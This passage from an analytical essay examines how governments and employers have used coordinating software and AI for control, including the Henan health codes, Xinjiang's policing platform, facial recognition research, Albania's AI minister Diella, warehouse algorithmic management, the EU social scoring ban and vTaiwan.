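Researchers could not ethically threaten people's housing to test whether this suppresses dissent, but they could run milder experiments. One could randomly tell some groups that their names will appear beside their opinions and others that they will stay anonymous, then compare how many objections reach the mediator. Another could take a small sum, agreed in advance, from anyone who declined to endorse the final statement. If the prospect of losing two pounds made people noticeably more likely to endorse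 it, endorsement figures from a system that controlled people's homes would be very weak evidence of real agreement.

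## What governments and employers have done with coordinating algorithms

Some governments and employers already use software that affects whether people can travel, keep their jobs or stay out of detention. In most cases that went badly, the software was fairly simple and the people who ran it already had the power to punish. The software let them reach more people with fewer helpers.

### Health codes in Henan

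China introduced health codes in 2020 to solve a coordination problem. Nobody could tell who had been exposed to Covid, so either everyone stayed at home or infected people mixed with others. A phone app gave each person a coloured code, and people with green codes could go out. Sixth Tone explains that the codes determined who could enter public places, and that red codes were only for infected people and their close contacts.

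In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and some customers planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

The city's discipline commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a site code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou site code that somebody sent them. Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post reports that the officials responsible were in charge of "social control" in the city's Covid task force. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names the two who made the decision: Feng Xianbin, a deputy head of the Communist Party committee that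 oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang Linlin, who led its Communist Youth League. Three others carried it out.

All five were disciplined, and Feng, who received the heaviest punishment, lost his posts. The commission began investigating only after depositors complained online and to journalists. In early July, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), more depositors' codes turned red, and many turned green again as soon as their owners called a city hotline. On 10 July hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then began repaying the smaller depositors.

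AI had almost nothing to do with this. The central government's objective was to control an epidemic, and two city officials substituted their own by having someone change entries in a database. But the app removed a protection that people had before. Without it, the officials would have needed police in many towns to find and stop each of the 1,317 depositors, and some of those police might have asked why. With the app, guards at stations and shops enforced the officials' decision without knowing about it, so they had no reason to refuse. The depositors couldn't opt out, because they needed a code to enter a station, a shop or an office.

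### China's social credit system

China's social credit system, which the government set out in a 2014 plan, has grown into a loose collection of financial credit records, ratings of companies, official blacklists and local experiments. It has no single score that AI calculates for every citizen, although popular accounts often describe one. Vincent Brussee points out in *China's Social Credit System Is Actually Quite Boring* (2021) that most of the system concerns businesses and that its technology is basic. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports mistook for a government score, is a commercial product from the company behind the payment app Alipay.

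Some Chinese cities tried scoring residents. In Rongcheng, everyone started with 1,000 points, lost five for a traffic ticket and could gain 30 for a heroic act. Officials and appointed residents supplied much of the information by recording what their neighbours did. High scorers got small benefits such as cheaper heating. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop punishing people under the social credit system without a legal basis.

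The harshest part for individuals is a blacklist that the Supreme People's Court has run since 2013, for people who fail to comply with court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. People on it can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy train tickets, though one person could account for dozens of those attempts.

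Courts in many countries seize wages or passports to make people pay, and a debtor in China can usually leave the list by paying. The list is more worrying when the judgment is political. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and then found that he could not book a flight. He said he had paid and apologised, but the court did not accept the apology. The ruling against him came from a court that answers to the Party, not from an algorithm that judged his loyalty, and a shared database then sent the ruling to every airline.

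Social credit is therefore poor evidence that AI can run a society, but it is good evidence of what happens when penalties are merged, since a debt to one person can restrict the debtor's dealings with many unrelated companies. Hayek feared this might happen if separate authorities each picked the most effective tool. The system doesn't meet the four conditions for totalitarian control by itself, because it leaves most of private life alone and most people have little to do with it.

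### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform comes closest to meeting those conditions. Police use it in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where Uyghurs and other Muslim peoples live. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and reverse engineered it with Cure53, a German security company.

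The app had three main functions. Officials used it to record personal details, from a resident's blood type to the colour of their car, and to report behaviour that seemed suspicious, such as avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours or enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. They also received orders through it to investigate people the platform had flagged. The platform might flag someone for using too much electricity, driving a car registered to someone else, or having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on their phone.

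Checkpoints across the region sent data to the platform, so the authorities could also use it to stop people from travelling. They had collected many residents' passports, which made leaving impossible. Not owning a smartphone could itself look suspicious.

Human Rights Watch found that the platform used simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver isn't the owner, alert an officer". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) contrasts the simple rules that determined who was detained with the advanced data-gathering cameras, some of which could pick out Uyghur faces.

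A leaked police bulletin, published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as part of the *China Cables*, shows how often officials acted on the platform's alerts. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and formally detained another 706, so about two in three lost their liberty. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region, and found that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful behaviour. One woman was flagged for a "link to a sensitive country" because her sister had phoned her from abroad.

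China's government says the camps in Xinjiang were vocational schools that people attended to escape extremism. Former detainees describe guards, beatings, and lessons in which they had to renounce their religious habits and praise the Party. Outside the camps, residents had to attend flag-raising ceremonies and host officials in their homes. In 2017, the state therefore controlled most of life in Xinjiang, severely punished refusal, left no room for independent organisation, and demanded active conformity.

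The Party had decided on mass detention before the platform flagged anyone. It set the objective, built the camps and recruited tens of thousands of extra police. Better software might have flagged fewer harmless people, but officials had little interest in accuracy, since they treated ordinary religious practice as a threat. The platform increased the scale of the campaign by giving each village official a list of names and recording when an official ignored it.

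### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

Researchers can't tell from Xinjiang how much surveillance technology adds to ordinary policing, because both changed there at the same time. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure the effect across China by combining nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

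Beraja and his co-authors found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Cities that expect trouble might buy more cameras anyway, so simply comparing cities with and without them would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which the police can't control and which affects protests, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Suppose fine weather normally raises protests in a city from 10 to 16 a month, but only from 10 to 12 in similar cities that had already bought facial recognition. The technology, or something that came with it, would then have prevented four protests. The real data showed a similar pattern, with fine weather leading to less extra unrest where police had bought more of the technology.

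Companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government facial-recognition contract than before, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression thus funded innovation, which many economists had expected dictatorship to stifle.

The estimate for unrest is somewhat uncertain. The protest count relies on news reports, so a city that got better at suppressing news would look calmer than it was. Police who buy cameras may also hire more informers, who could account for part of the effect. And the data end before November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though police later traced and detained some of the protesters, partly through phone records.

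Protests over wages and unfinished homes have continued as well. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor counted 937 in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. This suggests that facial recognition makes protest riskier without ending it, as in Iran. It is still consistent with *AI-tocracy*, since there might have been more protests without the cameras.

In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. The purchases coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. The technology may have contributed to that decline, or governments that were already dismantling checks on their power may have been more likely to buy it.

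### Surveillance systems in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems, three of them from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They expected to find different patterns in democracies and dictatorships, but found similar weaknesses in both. Besides the Xinjiang platform, they studied these five:

| System | Stated purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
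| Sfera, Moscow | Easier payment on the metro | By 2022 police had detained 141 residents it identified, for taking part in protests |
| Lavender, Israel and Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target, although about 10% of identifications were wrong |
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras, United States | Fighting crime | Officers gave vague reasons for searches, and informal data sharing got round state laws |
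| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects | Police had wide discretion, because Britain relied on a patchwork of recommendations |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests, and the city scrapped it |

Moscow's metro face-recognition system is the closest parallel to Henan. Passengers knew it as a way to pay without a ticket, but police then used it to arrest past protesters before public holidays, when they might protest again. Passengers could decline to pay by face, but they couldn't ride the metro without passing the cameras. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services, so it doesn't protect passengers from the people most likely to misuse the system.

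Several causes recur across the comparison, such as linking databases that officials had kept apart and relying on staff to follow rules that nobody enforces. Dispersed ownership is also not always a safeguard. Police forces, businesses and residents' associations run Flock cameras in more than 6,000 American communities, and no single body can switch the network off or be held accountable for its abuse. This counts against the hope that decentralised AI will prevent control, although a dispersed network is also harder for one ruler to command.

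Sania and colleagues' findings do not show that the type of government matters little. They chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so they were bound to find features that could help an authoritarian. They left features that might hold such systems in check for later work. The only system on their list that officials formally dismantled belonged to Amsterdam, a democratic city where outsiders could inspect it. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw found that the developers had corrected the system's original bias, but the live trial showed a new bias against Dutch citizens and women. City officials published the results and abandoned the system. People in Moscow have no comparable way to stop Sfera.

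US federal agencies hold a great deal of data that people supplied for other purposes, and an executive order in March 2025 told them to share more of it with each other. That summer immigration authorities asked the tax agency for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and it supplied about 47,000. People could not avoid such a transfer by withholding their data, because they have to file taxes, but in November 2025 a federal judge suspended the arrangement as probably unlawful.

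Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that agencies can also legally buy enough commercial records to connect an anonymous social media account to a name and perhaps a home address. Ball worked on the Guardian's reporting of the files that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. At that time the National Security Agency collected far more than its staff could analyse, and the main success it could show Congress was tracing an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Language models can now read such material as it arrives, so Ball thinks mass surveillance now depends on policy and budgets.

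Ball opens with a scene, set in a possible near future, in which federal agents use AI personas to infiltrate protest groups. The scene shows what the technology could do but isn't evidence that any agency has done it. Still, mass surveillance of Americans was one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the company would have had less reason to insist if such surveillance were far-fetched.

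### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. He promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW. Diella has a human face and voice, and its speech to parliament that month included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

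Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* treats Diella's appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. According to the Tirana Times, the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella. He therefore sets its objective and answers for its decisions, as he would for other office software.

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By that September, according to the Albanian government, it had handled 972,000 interactions and digitally sealed 36,000 documents. This clerical work is useful, but Albania closed most of its service counters in 2022, so people who dislike the website have few other ways to get a certificate. When hackers attacked the government's systems in July 2022, officials had to take the site offline, which made many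 services unavailable.

There is much less evidence that Diella decides anything about tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW in early 2026 that nobody outside knew whether it had been trained to act independently. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella's role in tenders had not yet begun and that the government had not fully explained how it would work. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that built Diella of taking bribes and rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation continues, and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's development.

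On 17 November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement, and the public broadcaster still called Diella a minister (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). According to the same source, a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Rama said Diella would oversee the process (24 Ore, *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026).

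The people who write an AI system's criteria and enter its data can take bribes, even though the system can't. If officials wanted a particular builder to win, they could require experience that only that builder has, and a program that applied the criteria correctly would pick that builder every time. A losing company could once blame a corrupt official, but it might find it harder to challenge a result that the government calls incorruptible, particularly since companies that build public roads have no other customer. Publishing the criteria before each tender and letting companies appeal to a body outside the prime minister's control would reduce corruption more than the avatar would.

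### Software that manages workers

Employers have gone further than governments in letting software direct people from minute to minute. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that assigns tasks, monitors workers or evaluates them. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. It found such software in 90% of the American firms, an average of 79% of those in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of those in Japan.

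Those figures include simple tools such as shift planners, so they don't mean that AI runs nine in ten American workplaces. Most managers thought the software improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds had at least one worry about it, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a bad decision, that they couldn't follow its logic, or that it didn't protect workers' health. These worries are striking because managers usually choose the tools and don't have to follow their instructions.

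Workers in Europe report less intrusive arrangements than one might expect from the managers' figures. In a 2025 survey of about 70,000 workers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 37% said their employer digitally monitored their working hours, and 24% said software automatically allocated their working time.

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case of automated discipline. Documents that The Verge published in 2019 showed that a system tracked each worker's package-handling speed and time off task, and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. One Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 of its roughly 2,500 full-time staff for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system and that it retrained people before dismissing them.

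This is close to the automatic gate in the Soviet comparison, except that a supervisor can still overrule it. Unlike workers under Stalin's decree, Amazon workers can quit without going to prison, and the company controls their shifts but not their homes. Quitting helps less if every warehouse in the area buys similar software.

Employers can use the same kind of data against workers who organise. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, scored its shops on how likely their staff were to form a union. The score drew on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover and the distance to the nearest union office. A company can use such scores to improve conditions in shops where staff are unhappy, or to send in managers to talk them out of joining a union.

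Here too, most of the control comes from power the owner already had, since employers were timing workers with stopwatches more than a century ago. Software lets them do it continuously and cheaply. Laws can still limit this control. Since 2022, California has required warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that stop them from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two sites, which Amazon disputed. In the European Union, under a directive on platform work, only a human may suspend or dismiss people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

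### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring by both governments and companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from.

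A council that uses AI to rank families for housing breaks the ban if it moves a family down the list because the children returned library books late. A water company that lowers its own credit rating for a customer who didn't pay for water probably doesn't, since the data and the penalty belong to the same relationship. Such a rule directly addresses the danger that a water company, a landlord and an employer might pool their penalties.

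The Act would not have covered every case described here. It applies only to AI systems, which arguably excludes two officials having a colour changed in a database, as well as China's court blacklist, which is mostly a shared list of names. The Act also exempts systems that governments use solely for national security, and officials in Xinjiang would have been quick to claim that exemption.

The EU's ban on social scoring took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. From 2 August 2025, authorities could fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, but many member states missed the deadline, set for the same day, to name those authorities. By the end of 2025, no authority had announced a fine for social scoring.

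A dispute in France shows how hard it may be to tell which scoring systems the coming ban covers. The country's family benefits agency gives each household that receives benefits a risk score to help it choose whom to investigate for overpayments. In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminates against people with low incomes and disabilities. Amnesty also suggested that the score might fall under the ban. The agency can reply that it uses data about benefits to check benefits. People who depend on the payments can't avoid being scored, so it matters a great deal to them whether regulators treat an investigation as harm.

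### vTaiwan and tools that only advise

Volunteers from the Taiwanese civic technology group g0v started vTaiwan in 2014 to help the government consult the public on new laws. It used Polis, a program that maps opinions. Ministries and volunteers chose the topics together. Participation was voluntary, and nobody lost a service or a permit for staying away or disagreeing.

Its first big test was Uber, which had entered Taiwan without following the rules for taxis. In 2015, drivers, passengers and other residents spent several weeks voting on each other's statements. They began in opposing camps but came to agree on points such as registration and insurance for drivers. The government put several of these points into new taxi regulations and enforced them strictly enough that Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017. The state still used coercion, but through published rules that voters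 could later change, and the software had no part in enforcing them.

Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, 80% of which had led to government action. Most concerned digital policy. One was online alcohol sales, where about 450 people helped end a deadlock that had lasted years. Few people took part in vTaiwan, and those who did were comfortable discussing regulation online.

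vTaiwan depended far more on politicians' willingness to listen than on the simple statistics in Polis. Ministers had agreed to take part after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which students occupied parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. When that pressure faded, ministries brought fewer issues to vTaiwan. They did not have to act on the results, and one legislator called vTaiwan a tiger without teeth.

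Taiwan has since tried adding AI to the same advisory approach. In 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements in small groups. AI helped summarise their conversations. Parliament passed a law that year making platforms responsible for verifying advertisers.

A government can give such a tool more influence without giving it any power over citizens. On Join, a separate website that Taiwan's government runs, the relevant ministry must reply publicly to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures within 60 days. The ministry may refuse the request, but it must give its reasons.
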